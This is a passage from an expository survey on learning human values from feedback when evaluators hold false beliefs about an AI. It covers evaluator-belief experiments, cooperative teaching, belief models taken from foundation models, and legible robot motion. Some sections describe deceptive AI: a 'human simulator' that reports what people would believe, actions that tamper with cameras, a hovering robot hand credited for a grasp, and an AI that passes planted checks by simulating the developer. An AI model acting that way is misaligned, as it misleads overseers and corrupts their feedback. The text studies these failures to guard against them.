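| Advantage, believing the AI loses 70% of the time | −3.6 | 2.7% |

Using the wrong account can badly distort what a developer learns about people's values. Suppose the evaluator chooses the risky clip only 2.7% of the time because they believe the AI usually loses. A developer who assumed the evaluator was imagining perfect play would conclude that even the best result of the risky action was worth −4 points, because 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6, when the evaluator actually values winning at 10.

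### Which belief leads to the best training

Developers want an AI to behave perfectly, and Dandekar and colleagues show that evaluators should judge actions as if it will go on to do so under ideal conditions, where evaluators give unlimited preferences without random errors and the AI can learn any policy. Real training uses a limited number of preferences, and the AI may have physical or computational limits. Evaluators should then hold whichever belief leads them to give the preferences that produce the best AI training can achieve. If the AI will still lose 70% of the time after training, an evaluator who knows this will steer it towards the safe action.

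They also prove a limit on how much a mistaken belief can cost. Let δ be the difference between the ideal Q-value of an action and the evaluator's Q-value, and let γ be the discount. Then

reward after training with the mistaken belief ≥ reward after training with the ideal belief − δ / (1 − γ).

The proof requires several assumptions:

- Evaluators compare a finite number of clips, each showing a single action.
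- They always choose the clip that seems better to them.
- The AI stores a separate action for each situation, so what it learns in one does not affect another.
- Training produces an AI that respects every preference and always takes the same action in the same situation.

Because of the last assumption, the losses in the example must come from bad luck, such as a slipping wheel, not from the AI sometimes choosing to lose.

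If the AI will lose 70% of the time but the evaluator believes it will lose 20% of the time, δ is 5.4 − (−3.6) = 9, and the formula gives an upper limit of 9 / 0.1 = 90 points on the loss. The actual loss is 3.6, the difference between the safe action's 0 and the risky action's −3.6. No policy in this example could lose close to 90 points, because the worst possible total is −9. The limit is so high because the formula allows for an AI that repeats its mistake at every step, while the AI in this example can make it only once.

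A tighter version in the paper's appendix accounts for how often the AI reaches the situation. It allows a loss of up to 9 points here, which is still two and a half times the actual loss. The rest of the gap arises because the size of an error matters only if it changes the evaluator's choice. Anyone who puts the chance of losing below 50% will prefer the risky action, and the loss after training will be 3.6 points whether they said 49% or 0%. Someone who said 51% would also be far from the truth but would choose correctly.

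This creates a problem with the definition of δ. Dandekar and colleagues say to measure δ from the nearest ideal belief, and many beliefs lead to the right choice. An evaluator who values the risky action at 0.1 is barely more than 0.1 away from one of them, so the formula would limit the loss to about 1 point, when the actual loss is 3.6. The bound therefore holds only if δ is the distance from an accurate belief about the AI, as it is in the proof.

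### A test with simulated evaluators

The proof does not cover AI systems that generalise from one situation to another, as most do. Dandekar and colleagues studied this case in simulation. An agent had to cross a grid of 49 squares to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. On a fixed share of its moves, it acted at random instead of following its plan. Simulated evaluators judged 100 random trajectories based on what they believed this share to be, rightly or wrongly. The researchers then trained the agent on the resulting preferences. The next table shows the trained agent's average return, where higher is better.

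| Random moves the evaluator assumes | Agent makes none | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Three of the four agents did best with evaluators who were right about their abilities. The exception was the agent that made 10% of its moves at random, which did much better with evaluators who assumed it was perfect (3.11) than with evaluators who were right about it (1.47). When the agent made 30% or 50% of its moves at random, evaluators who assumed it was perfect taught it to walk close to the cliff, and it often fell off.

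A more accurate belief did not reliably help. When the agent made half its moves at random, evaluators who assumed 10% of its moves were random did worse than those who assumed none were, although their belief was closer to the truth. When the agent made 30% of its moves at random, evaluators with the correct belief did only 0.37 points better than those who assumed it was perfect. Pessimism could do more harm than optimism. Evaluators who assumed that a perfect agent made half its moves at random lowered its return by 4.45 points, while those who assumed that an agent making half its moves at random was perfect lowered its return by only 1.09.

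The experiment supports the claim that assuming an AI is perfect can be harmful when it is very unreliable. It does not support the claim that developers should correct every error in evaluators' beliefs, because the correction made the agent worse in the 10% column. The simulated evaluators were designed to follow the belief-based formula, so the results cannot show whether real people follow it.

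### The driving study

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs about ability affect real preferences by asking 259 people to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. They randomly divided the participants into three groups. Before comparing the clips, one group saw a video of the car obeying traffic laws and successfully overtaking a slower car, another saw it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and the third saw no video.

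Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, and the clips in each pair covered the same route for the same length of time. In one, the car drove faster, in a way that could be dangerous if it made a mistake, and in the other it drove more cautiously. For example, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one clip and stayed behind it in the other. The instructions explained that people's answers would help improve the car, which encouraged them to consider what it might do after learning from those answers.

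The researchers removed participants who failed attention checks, which left 146, and then randomly removed a few more so that each group had 46 people. They averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the car crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen it drive well did (p = 0.015 after correcting for multiple comparisons). The effect, a Cliff's delta of 0.31, was one the researchers call small. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random person from one group scores higher than a random person from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. If there were no ties, 0.31 would mean that the person who saw the crash preferred more cautious driving in about two out of three such pairs.

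Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video (p = 0.229 for the crash video and 0.847 for the good-driving video). The study therefore does not show whether the crash made people more cautious, the good driving made them bolder, or both.

The experiment is good evidence that showing people how an AI behaves can change the preferences they give, but weaker evidence that this happened through beliefs about the car's ability. After the videos, participants wrote about which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated how safe these comments made the car sound. Comments from people who had seen the crash got lower ratings, but these people may just have been describing the video. A crash can also make people think about danger in general. To test for this, a fourth group could have watched a human driver crash a different car, which would be just as frightening but would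 reveal nothing about the AI. Asking participants to predict whether the car would complete each manoeuvre would have measured their beliefs more directly.

The confidence filter may also have affected the result. Dandekar and colleagues used it because unsure answers on online platforms often come from people rushing. But the videos could have changed which pairs people felt extremely confident about. If so, the groups' averages would come from different pairs of clips, and random assignment would no longer guarantee a fair comparison.

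The researchers also did not train a car on these preferences, so it remains untested with real people whether more accurate beliefs would produce a better driver, and by how much. They nevertheless recommend telling evaluators about an AI's known limitations, or showing them its current behaviour repeatedly as training goes on. They add that the examples should be representative, because a developer could use selected clips to manipulate evaluators. But the belief that matters is about the AI after training, and an evaluator who has just watched an early version fail may expect too little of the final one. In the grid experiment, expecting too little of a good agent was the worse mistake.

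### When people try to teach

The participants in the driving study knew that the car would learn from their answers. People who believe this may choose the answers they think will teach the AI the right lesson instead of giving their honest opinion of each clip. For example, an evaluator who finds a car too timid might choose a clip in which it drives slightly too fast, hoping to make it less timid. A developer who took that answer literally would conclude that the evaluator likes fast driving.

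Researchers have studied teaching mostly with demonstrations, in which a person performs a task and the AI tries to work out their goal. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe this as a game between a person and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the person's values, but only the person knows them, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the robot watches someone who acts as if it were not there. For instance, a person teaching a robot to make coffee would help it more by showing it where the spare coffee is than by making coffee efficiently.

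One example shows why a good teacher would not simply do the task as well as possible. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot does not know.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples slightly more. If they ignore the robot, they will make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that takes this choice at face value will conclude only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate will be 0.25, so it will make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the items are worth 1.00, but the robot will conclude that the person values both equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 points on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues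 calculate that the person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

They also simulated people who guided a robot around a map with several rewarding areas. The simulated expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The simulated teacher visited other good areas too, and the robot later earned more. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve such games, which also works without assuming that the person is fully rational. In its solutions, too, the person teaches and the robot interprets the behaviour as teaching. These results show what an ideal teacher would do, but real people can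 teach this well only if they understand fairly accurately how the robot learns.

### Assuming the wrong kind of teacher

A robot that learns from a person has to assume either that the person is teaching it or that they are just doing the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare the two ways this assumption can be wrong. For example, a robot might watch a person to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a "literal" person, who just wants to reach their destination, is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a "pedagogic" person, who wants to teach the robot, always uses the grass. Neither walks on the grass if it is forbidden.

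Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the grass is allowed, and then sees the person use the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it lowers this probability to 1/3. If it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. The table shows the average Brier score of the robot's conclusion (lower is better) if the grass is in fact allowed half the time.

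| The robot assumes | Person is literal | Person is teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A literal person | 0.167 | 0.056 |
| A teacher | 0.250 | 0 |

A robot that mistakes a teacher for a literal person learns too little (0.056), while one that mistakes a literal person for a teacher becomes certain of things that may be false (0.250). Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake never gives a better result than the first in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff. Their proof compares both mistakes with the case where a robot correctly reads a literal person. The first mistake gives a result at least as good as that case, because teaching a robot that expects literal behaviour must work at least as well as acting literally, or it would not be good teaching. The second gives a result no better than that case, because with a literal person, a robot that expects literal behaviour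 does at least as well as one that expects teaching. The proof also shows that, with a teacher, a robot that correctly expects teaching does at least as well as one that does not.

A designer can't choose between the assumptions from the proof alone, because the better choice also depends on how many people teach. With the numbers in the table, assuming that a person is teaching is better on average if more than 60% of people are.

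Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants moved through a grid of coloured tiles, knowing which colours were safe and which would make them lose 2 points, and earned 10 points for reaching the goal. Under one version of the instructions, people were rewarded only for their own moves. Under the other, they were told that a learner would watch the demonstration and that the learner's points would be added to their own bonus. People given the second version were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles, which earned them nothing directly but showed that the tiles were safe.

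Each robot had to work out which of eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was correct. As the proof predicts, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with literal people than the robot that expected literal behaviour did with teachers. The robot that expected literal behaviour also did slightly better than the other robot with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. Poor fitting is an unlikely explanation, because the model of teaching came from cognitive science and its settings were the ones that best matched these same demonstrations.

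Part of the reason may be that people vary. The teaching model described only 70% of the people in the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the other robot's barely changed. The robot that expected teaching was still the more accurate of the two, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways that the researchers did not identify.

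The learner in this experiment was supposed to be another person, not an AI. People may teach an AI differently if they think it needs more repetition or cannot take a hint. The experiment shows that people change their demonstrations for a learner, but a developer would need new data to find out how they teach a particular AI.

An obvious remedy is to give the robot a model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately. Milli and Dragan tried a mixture of the two models, which predicted the teaching group much better than either did alone but did not improve the robot's conclusions. They use a small example to show that one model can predict behaviour better than another and still infer goals worse. Of nine people, three have goal A and six have goal B. Two of those with goal A take action 1 and one takes action 2. Two of those with goal B take action 2 and four take action 3. One model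 matches these frequencies exactly. The other infers goals better, even though it wrongly predicts that people with goal B take action 2 two-thirds of the time.

Only action 2 is ambiguous. A robot that starts by giving both goals equal probability and then sees action 2 will give goal B a probability of 1/2 with the accurate model and 2/3 with the inaccurate one. The second figure matches the data, since two of the three people who took action 2 had goal B. The inaccurate model does better here because its error cancels out the robot's false assumption that both goals are equally common. If the robot had known that goal B was twice as common, the accurate model would also have given 2/3.

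A developer who wants to infer people's values should therefore test a model on people whose goals are already known, as in the experiment with the coloured tiles, rather than rely only on how well it predicts what people do.

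## Working with a belief model that is only approximately right

To correct feedback for evaluators' false beliefs, a developer needs to know which features of the AI's behaviour the evaluators care about and how strongly they believed each one was present. Nobody can specify either exactly. An evaluator of a coding agent's work might say that she cares about correctness, security and intact tests, but also mark down unnecessarily large changes without mentioning size. A developer whose list of features omits size will attribute her preference for small changes to some other feature, such as security.

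Lang and Forré therefore ask how far a developer's belief model can differ from the true one and still lead to the right values. Their answer depends on a relation they call covering.

### Covering

In this theory, an evaluator's values determine a score for every trajectory, and their values and beliefs together determine the feedback they give on every observation. One belief model covers another if it can express every pairing of trajectory scores and feedback that the other can. The covering model may use different features, and more of them.

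Lang and Forré illustrate this with a button-pressing example with symmetric positions. In a simplified version with invented details, a robot arm can press a button on its left or one on its right. The evaluator gives 3 points for pressing either button. The camera hides the gap between finger and button, so the evaluator mistakes hovering for pressing and also gives 3 points for hovering.

A narrow belief model has one feature, "a button was pressed", while a broad model has two, "the left button was pressed" and "the right button was pressed". The broad model covers the narrow one because it can give both buttons the same value, but not vice versa, because the narrow model cannot represent a preference for one side. The table shows what a developer would infer with each model from clips of the hovering arm, including a case where the right button sounds an alarm and the evaluator gives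 it −1.

| Evaluator's values | Clips the evaluator scores | Narrow model infers | Broad model infers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both buttons worth 3 | Left and right | Any press is worth 3 | Left 3, right 3 |
| Both buttons worth 3 | Left only | Any press is worth 3 | Left 3, right unknown |
| Left 3, right −1 | Left and right | Any press is worth 1, as a compromise | Left 3, right −1 |
| Left 3, right −1 | Left only | Any press is worth 3 | Left 3, right unknown |

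When the evaluator scores clips of both sides, the broad model gives the right values without the developer needing to know beforehand whether the sides matter. Both models correctly give hovering no points, because the arm pressed nothing. When the evaluator scores only the left side, the broad model does not determine the right button's value. The narrow model infers it by assuming symmetry, which is correct in the second row but wrong by 4 points in the last. The developer could not detect that error from the feedback.

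Lang and Forré prove that a belief model leads to the right values if it covers the true model and is complete, meaning that the feedback fixes the score of every trajectory. Because the model covers the true one, some setting of its values reproduces the evaluator's feedback and gives every trajectory the right score. The developer sees only the feedback and may find a different setting that reproduces it equally well. But because the model is complete, any two settings that reproduce the same feedback give every trajectory the same score, so the developer's setting also gives the right scores.

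A broad model can more easily cover the true one, but it is harder to make complete. Suppose the button could be in any of 25 places on a five-by-five grid, and the evaluator gives two places the same value if rotating or reflecting the grid maps one to the other. There are then only six kinds of place. A model that includes this symmetry needs clips of six places, one of each kind, while a model with a separate feature for each place needs clips of all 25. The argument also assumes that the developer knows the evaluator's exact score for every observation. With a limited number of noisy judgements, a broad model leaves even more undecided.

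### Taking the belief model from a foundation model

The features in a covering model do not need names, so Lang and Forré propose taking them from a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. When it processes a video or a text, its network produces long lists of numbers called internal representations. A list may record whether a program is correct or whether a hand is touching a ball, even if nobody knows which numbers record it.

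A developer would first give the foundation model the full trajectory and record its internal representation. The developer would then give it only what the evaluator saw, along with a "belief prompt" that asks it to think like the evaluator, and record that representation too. Next, the developer would look for weights that reproduce the evaluator's feedback when applied to the second list:

feedback on an observation = weights × representation produced with the belief prompt.

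Here "×" means multiplying each number in the list by its own weight and adding up the products. Finally, the developer would apply the same weights to the representation of the full trajectory, to score what the AI actually did. If this worked for the robot hand from the 2017 experiment, the belief-prompted list would represent a grasp and the other list a hand hovering in front of the ball. The weights fitted to the praise would score grasping highly, and the hovering hand would get no credit for grasping.

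For the foundation model's representations to cover the evaluator's true belief model, it is enough that a linear translation connects them. A linear translation turns one list of numbers into another using only weighted sums. In the button example, it is simply

button pressed = left pressed + right pressed.

If a person's score is a weighted sum of human features, and each human feature is a weighted sum of the foundation model's numbers, then the score is also a weighted sum of the model's numbers. The developer can therefore fit those weights without finding the translation from the model's numbers to the human features.

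The translation has to meet two conditions:

- Applied to the representation of the full trajectory, it must give the features that the evaluator would recognise if they understood everything.
- Applied to the belief-prompted representation, it must give the features that the evaluator believes are present.

The same translation has to work both when the foundation model processes the trajectory and when it processes the belief prompt. Suppose one number in the list tracks whether a hand holds the ball in the first case, but how tidy the clip looks in the second. The developer would learn how much evaluators like tidy clips and then reward the AI for grasping the ball by that amount.

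In the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and report no experiment, and no one seems to have published a test since. The theorem does not show that any existing foundation model meets the two conditions. Completeness is also a problem, because a representation may contain thousands of numbers. If it has 4,000 and the developer has 500 judgements, many different sets of weights will reproduce the feedback perfectly, and some may score a new trajectory very differently.

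### Are the features really linear?

The proposal builds on research that treats features as directions in a model's internal representations. A researcher can look for such a direction with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum fitted to predict one chosen feature. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns a large set of directions and expresses each representation as a combination of a few of them. It could suggest features that nobody had thought to look for.

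A probe can appear to work because it detects something correlated with its target. If a coding agent usually makes small changes when it leaves the tests intact, a probe for "tests intact" may actually detect small changes. It would then misclassify a small change that deletes a test. A sparse autoencoder can reproduce most of a representation and still lose the part that contains a feature evaluators care about, or spread that feature over many dictionary entries.

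Some features may not be linear. Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as points on a circle. No weighted sum of the two coordinates, even with a constant added, can equal 1 for Tuesday and 0 for the other six days, because such a sum takes the same value at at most two points on a circle. A probe with a cut-off could still pick out Tuesday, but that isn't enough for the covering theorem, because a person's score depends on the strength of each feature and a linear translation can't include a cut-off. A probe that classifies clips accurately is therefore only partial evidence that the proposal would work.

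### Language models as stand-ins for evaluators

The belief prompt works only if the foundation model can represent a belief that differs from its own information. Otherwise, a language model that detects the flaw in a proof may wrongly predict that the evaluator would notice it too.

Evidence is mixed on how well language models reproduce people's beliefs, and little of it concerns beliefs about AI. The six models in the study of Reddit readers could not reproduce people's starting opinions. In the maze experiment, GPT-4o matched people's ratings much less closely than LaBToM did.

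The best evidence about people's beliefs about AI comes from the experiment by Vafa and colleagues, in which BERT learned to predict when seeing one answer would change a person's expectations. This suggests that even a small adapted model can learn regularities in how people judge AI. But BERT learned from thousands of examples and predicted what people said about question-answering, whereas the foundation-model proposal needs accurate internal representations of what evaluators believe about long and unfamiliar behaviour.

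A language model that reproduces only the average belief, rather than individual beliefs, can also lead the developer to misjudge what evaluators value. Suppose a correct program is worth 4 points to every evaluator and a broken one is worth 0. Half of them believe an agent's program is correct, and half believe it is broken. They compare it with a program that everyone believes is broken. Under the softmax choice rule, evaluators who believe the agent's program is correct choose it 98% of the time and the others choose it 50% of the time, so its overall share is 74%. If the language model assigns everyone the average belief of 0.5, the developer will infer that a correct program is worth only 2.1 points.

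Using the average belief would cause no error if evaluators gave scores instead of making comparisons. Their average score would be 2 points, and dividing it by the average belief of 0.5 would give the correct value of 4. A developer who uses comparisons therefore needs to test predictions for individual evaluators. They could ask each evaluator what they think happened in a clip, then check whether the language model predicts the answers better than a forecast that assigns everyone the average belief.

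### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal values

Better predictions of what people do would not solve the whole problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish a person's values from their irrationality. They model a person as a reward function, which expresses the person's values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases, such as forgetfulness, short-sighted planning and false beliefs.

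Any values can produce any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. The table gives four explanations for an evaluator who prefers the hovering robot hand to one that narrowly misses the ball.

| What the evaluator values | How the evaluator chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Grasping the ball | Mistakes hovering for grasping and chooses the clip that seems better |
| Hovering in front of the ball | Sees both clips correctly and chooses the better one |
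| Anything but hovering | Sees both clips correctly and always chooses the worse one |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit that has nothing to do with values |

Observing more of the evaluator's choices cannot rule out any of these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains even if the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an AI cannot rule out the last two explanations, absurd as they seem, by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Any explanation that reproduces the behaviour must contain enough information to generate that behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. "The person values nothing and just behaves this way" adds almost nothing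 to that description, so it is among the simplest explanations. They argue that a realistic account, with both values and biases, is longer.

Simplicity also can't distinguish a realistic account of a person's values from its opposite. An account that reverses both the values and how the person acts on them predicts the same behaviour. A program needs only a short extra instruction to make both reversals, so the reversed account is about as simple as the correct one.

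An AI that acts on the wrong explanation can do a lot of harm. Suppose it must press one of two buttons, and a person values one at 1 and the other at −1. If the AI cannot tell which is which and always presses the same one, it could lose 2 points compared with the best choice. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, half the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that if the person's values could be anything, no policy can guarantee a loss below half the maximum.

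Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity is partly informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is a single symbol. They argue that this would not happen in a reasonable language, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

Despite this result, people constantly infer each other's values, and they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from behaviour alone, and that an AI needs similar assumptions. A belief model supplies some of them. Asking evaluators what they saw also helps, but only if the developer assumes that their answers are sincere, because without that assumption the answers are just more behaviour to explain.

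### What a wrong model costs

Developers who use a model of people need to know how much harm its errors will do. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares two ways of inferring what simulated people want. One uses the correct model of each person's bias, and the other always assumes that people follow the softmax choice rule. In both randomly generated decision problems and a driving environment, using the wrong model impaired inference much more than differences between the biases did.

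In one example, a person is on a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. They plan at most four steps ahead, so they notice only the bottom reward and go there. Someone who follows the softmax rule would usually take that route only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. An AI that assumes the softmax rule therefore infers that the top reward is probably not much larger, even though the person never considered it.

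*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that even a small error in a model of human behaviour can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. The researchers prove this with adversarial biases, which they construct to do as much damage as possible. They also identify assumptions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error. Experiments on control tasks, with simulated and human data, support these results.

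Under the softmax choice rule, a small error in a model's predicted choice rate can have a small or large effect on the inferred gap between two scores. If people choose one clip 50% of the time and the model is wrong by 0.1 percentage points, the inferred gap changes by only 0.004. But a choice rate of 99.9% implies a gap of 6.9, and one of 99.99% implies a gap of 9.2, so an error of less than 0.1 percentage points changes the gap by 2.3. Closer to 100%, an error that small can change the gap by any amount. Near-unanimous choices are therefore poor evidence of how much better one option is, even though they show clearly which one people prefer.

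The invented robot-hand example shows what happens when a developer is wrong about what evaluators believe. Evaluators who mistook hovering for a grasp chose hovering over a near miss 88% of the time, compared with 27% for those who saw it correctly. Suppose one developer assumes every evaluator made the mistake, and infers the gap between a grasp and a near miss (the true gap is 2 points). Another assumes nobody did, and infers the gap between hovering and a near miss (the true gap is −1 point).

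| Evaluators who really made the mistake | Choose the hovering clip | Error if the developer assumes everyone did | Error if the developer assumes nobody did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 88% | 0 | 3.00 |
| 80% | 76% | 0.86 | 2.14 |
| 50% | 57% | 1.70 | 1.30 |
| 30% | 45% | 2.19 | 0.81 |
| 0% | 27% | 3.00 | 0 |

Correcting for the mistake is better than ignoring it only if more than about 58% of evaluators made it. If fewer than about 38% did, a developer who corrects for it would conclude that a grasp is worth less than a near miss. The developer could avoid most of this error by asking each evaluator, after they choose, whether the hand held the ball, and analysing the two groups separately.

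A simpler approach is to model only how much evaluators know. A 2024 workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry model, the softmax choice rule for two options, to account for their knowledge and judgement. Developers could add the adjustment to existing training methods without building a full belief model. In a basic version, the developer multiplies the gap between the two options' scores by a number between 0 and 1 that represents the evaluator's knowledge. With a multiplier of 0.2, a gap of 2 points gives the better option a 60% chance of being chosen instead of 88%, so the developer treats the choices of people who are mostly guessing as weaker evidence. But the multiplier never changes which option is more likely to be chosen, so this version could not correct the praise for the hovering hand.

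### The human simulator

An accurate model of evaluators' beliefs is also risky, because an AI could use it to tell people what they already believe. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program uses the predictions to find actions whose results look good. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The AI may have information about the tampering that does not appear on camera, and the problem is how to train it to report that information.

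Developers can train the AI on questions whose answers they know, hoping it will answer from its own information about the world. But they may get a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after looking at the camera footage and gives that as its answer. A human simulator gives the same answers as the intended AI except when the footage misleads people, so both score perfectly if the training questions include no such cases.

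Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define honesty as accurately reporting one's beliefs, and represent an AI's beliefs as a causal model of its surroundings. Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Developers can check its answers about these measurements. If nobody measured sunshine, the developers can't reward a correct answer about it, although the AI may be able to guess how sunny it was from the other measurements.

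No training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. This has been proved for AI systems that are "robustly capable", meaning that they behave in the best way for their training objective however conditions change. An honest AI and one that simulates the evaluation can both meet this standard, so a training method that does not favour one over the other may produce either.

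The theorem shows that methods that depend only on behaviour cannot make us certain that training has avoided a human simulator, not that training usually produces one. Methods that examine an AI's internal representations may do better, which is one reason to be interested in the foundation-model proposal. But that proposal could fail in the same way. If the representation of the full trajectory contained what evaluators would believe instead of what happened, it would match the belief-prompted representation. The correction would then have no effect, and the hovering hand would again get credit for a grasp.

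### Replies and practical checks

One reply is that training may favour honesty because an honest AI does not have to do the extra work of simulating a person. This is uncertain, because the AI may need a model of people for other tasks. Honest answers also take some work, since the AI has to translate its own representations into terms people understand. *ARC's first technical report* describes learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. Lang and Forré's theorem assumes that a linear mapping of this kind exists.

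Another reply is to let evaluators see more. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. A second camera would have shown the gap between the robot hand and the ball. But Friedl and colleagues doubt developers will ever observe every fact they care about. Some data is also hard to interpret. In another of their examples, a person receives all the laser measurements from a drone but cannot interpret them, while the drone's AI can use them to judge the shapes of objects.

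A practical check is to plant cases whose answers the developer knows but the evaluator does not. For example, the developer could film a simulated robot hand from an angle that hides any gap between the hand and the ball. The simulation records whether they touch. The developer would then ask evaluators what they saw, fit a probe for grasping on other clips, and apply it to both of the foundation model's representations. The next table shows how to interpret the results when the hand is hovering but the evaluators believe it is holding the ball.

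| Full trajectory | Belief prompt | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No grasp | Grasp | Both representations are right |
| Grasp | Grasp | The model represents evaluators' beliefs in both cases, or was itself mistaken about the trajectory |
| No grasp | No grasp | The belief prompt fails to reproduce the evaluators' mistake |
| Grasp | No grasp | The probe or the translation is unreliable |

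The test also needs ordinary clips in which the evaluators are right. Otherwise, a foundation model that always represented "no grasp" for full trajectories and "grasp" for belief prompts would pass without using any information from the clips.

Lang and Forré also suggest testing the method with synthetic evaluators, computer programs that stand in for people. Because researchers choose the programs' values and mistakes, they can check whether the method recovers those values. A failure would be strong evidence against the method, but a success would be weaker evidence for it, because real people may make mistakes that the researchers did not think of.

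Developers should keep some planted cases out of training, and preferably whole types of case, because an AI that has learned to recognise one kind of illusion may still repeat evaluators' beliefs on another. For example, they could train on misleading camera angles and test on coding agents that delete tests. They also need enough cases, because an AI that makes no errors on 60 planted cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 5% on similar cases, using a 95% confidence limit.

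Adding more planted cases cannot rule out an AI that simulates the well-informed developer instead of the evaluator. Somebody knows the answer in every planted case, so such an AI would pass them all, but it could still give a false answer when the developer is mistaken too.

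## Designing AI behaviour that people can anticipate

A designer who knows that people expect the wrong thing from an AI can either make it behave as they expect or change what they expect. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes this choice for robots that plan their own actions. Its example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Someone directing the robot may not know this and may think the tucking is a waste of time. The robot could topple over if it skipped this step, so the designer has to explain it instead. But if users expect a coding agent to ask before it publishes a change, making it ask may be easier than convincing all of them that it won't.

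Behaviour that fits people's expectations is often less efficient, and this inefficiency recurs every time the AI acts. Explaining the AI's behaviour doesn't require changing it, but explanations take time to read and help only those who read and remember them.

### Predictable and legible movement

Suppose a robot is about to pick up one of two cups. Its movement is predictable if it matches what someone who knows which cup the robot will take would expect. It is legible if someone who doesn't know can quickly and confidently work out the goal from the movement. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) argues that these two properties can conflict. Similarly, friends expect a person's diary to be in messy everyday handwriting, which a stranger may find hard to read.

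Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, measure both properties with a cost, C, which represents what the observer thinks the robot is trying to minimise, such as the length of its path. The lower the cost of a path, the more predictable it is:

predictability = exp(−C of the whole path).

Legibility depends on what the observer infers from the part of the movement they have seen so far. Dragan and Srinivasa calculate this by inverse planning:

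P(goal | opening) is proportional to P(goal) × exp(−extra cost),

where the extra cost is the cost of the opening, plus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from there, minus the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. A goal becomes less likely if the opening would be a wasteful way to reach it. The legibility of a path is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal during the movement, with early moments counting for more.

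In an invented example, reaching either cup from the start takes 10 units of effort, and the observer thinks each cup is equally likely to be the robot's goal. The robot can begin by moving straight towards the true goal or by curving away from the other cup.

| | Direct opening | Curved opening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the opening | 4 | 4.5 |
| Lowest remaining cost to the true goal | 6 | 6.2 |
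| Lowest remaining cost to the other goal | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| Total cost of reaching the true goal | 10 | 10.7 |
| Observer's probability for the true goal | 62% | 88% |

The starting costs and the cost of the opening are the same for both goals and cancel out, so the probability depends only on the difference between the remaining costs. It is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 62% for the direct opening and 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 88% for the curved one. The curve makes the goal much clearer but adds 0.7 to the cost, which halves the predictability score (exp(−0.7) ≈ 0.5).

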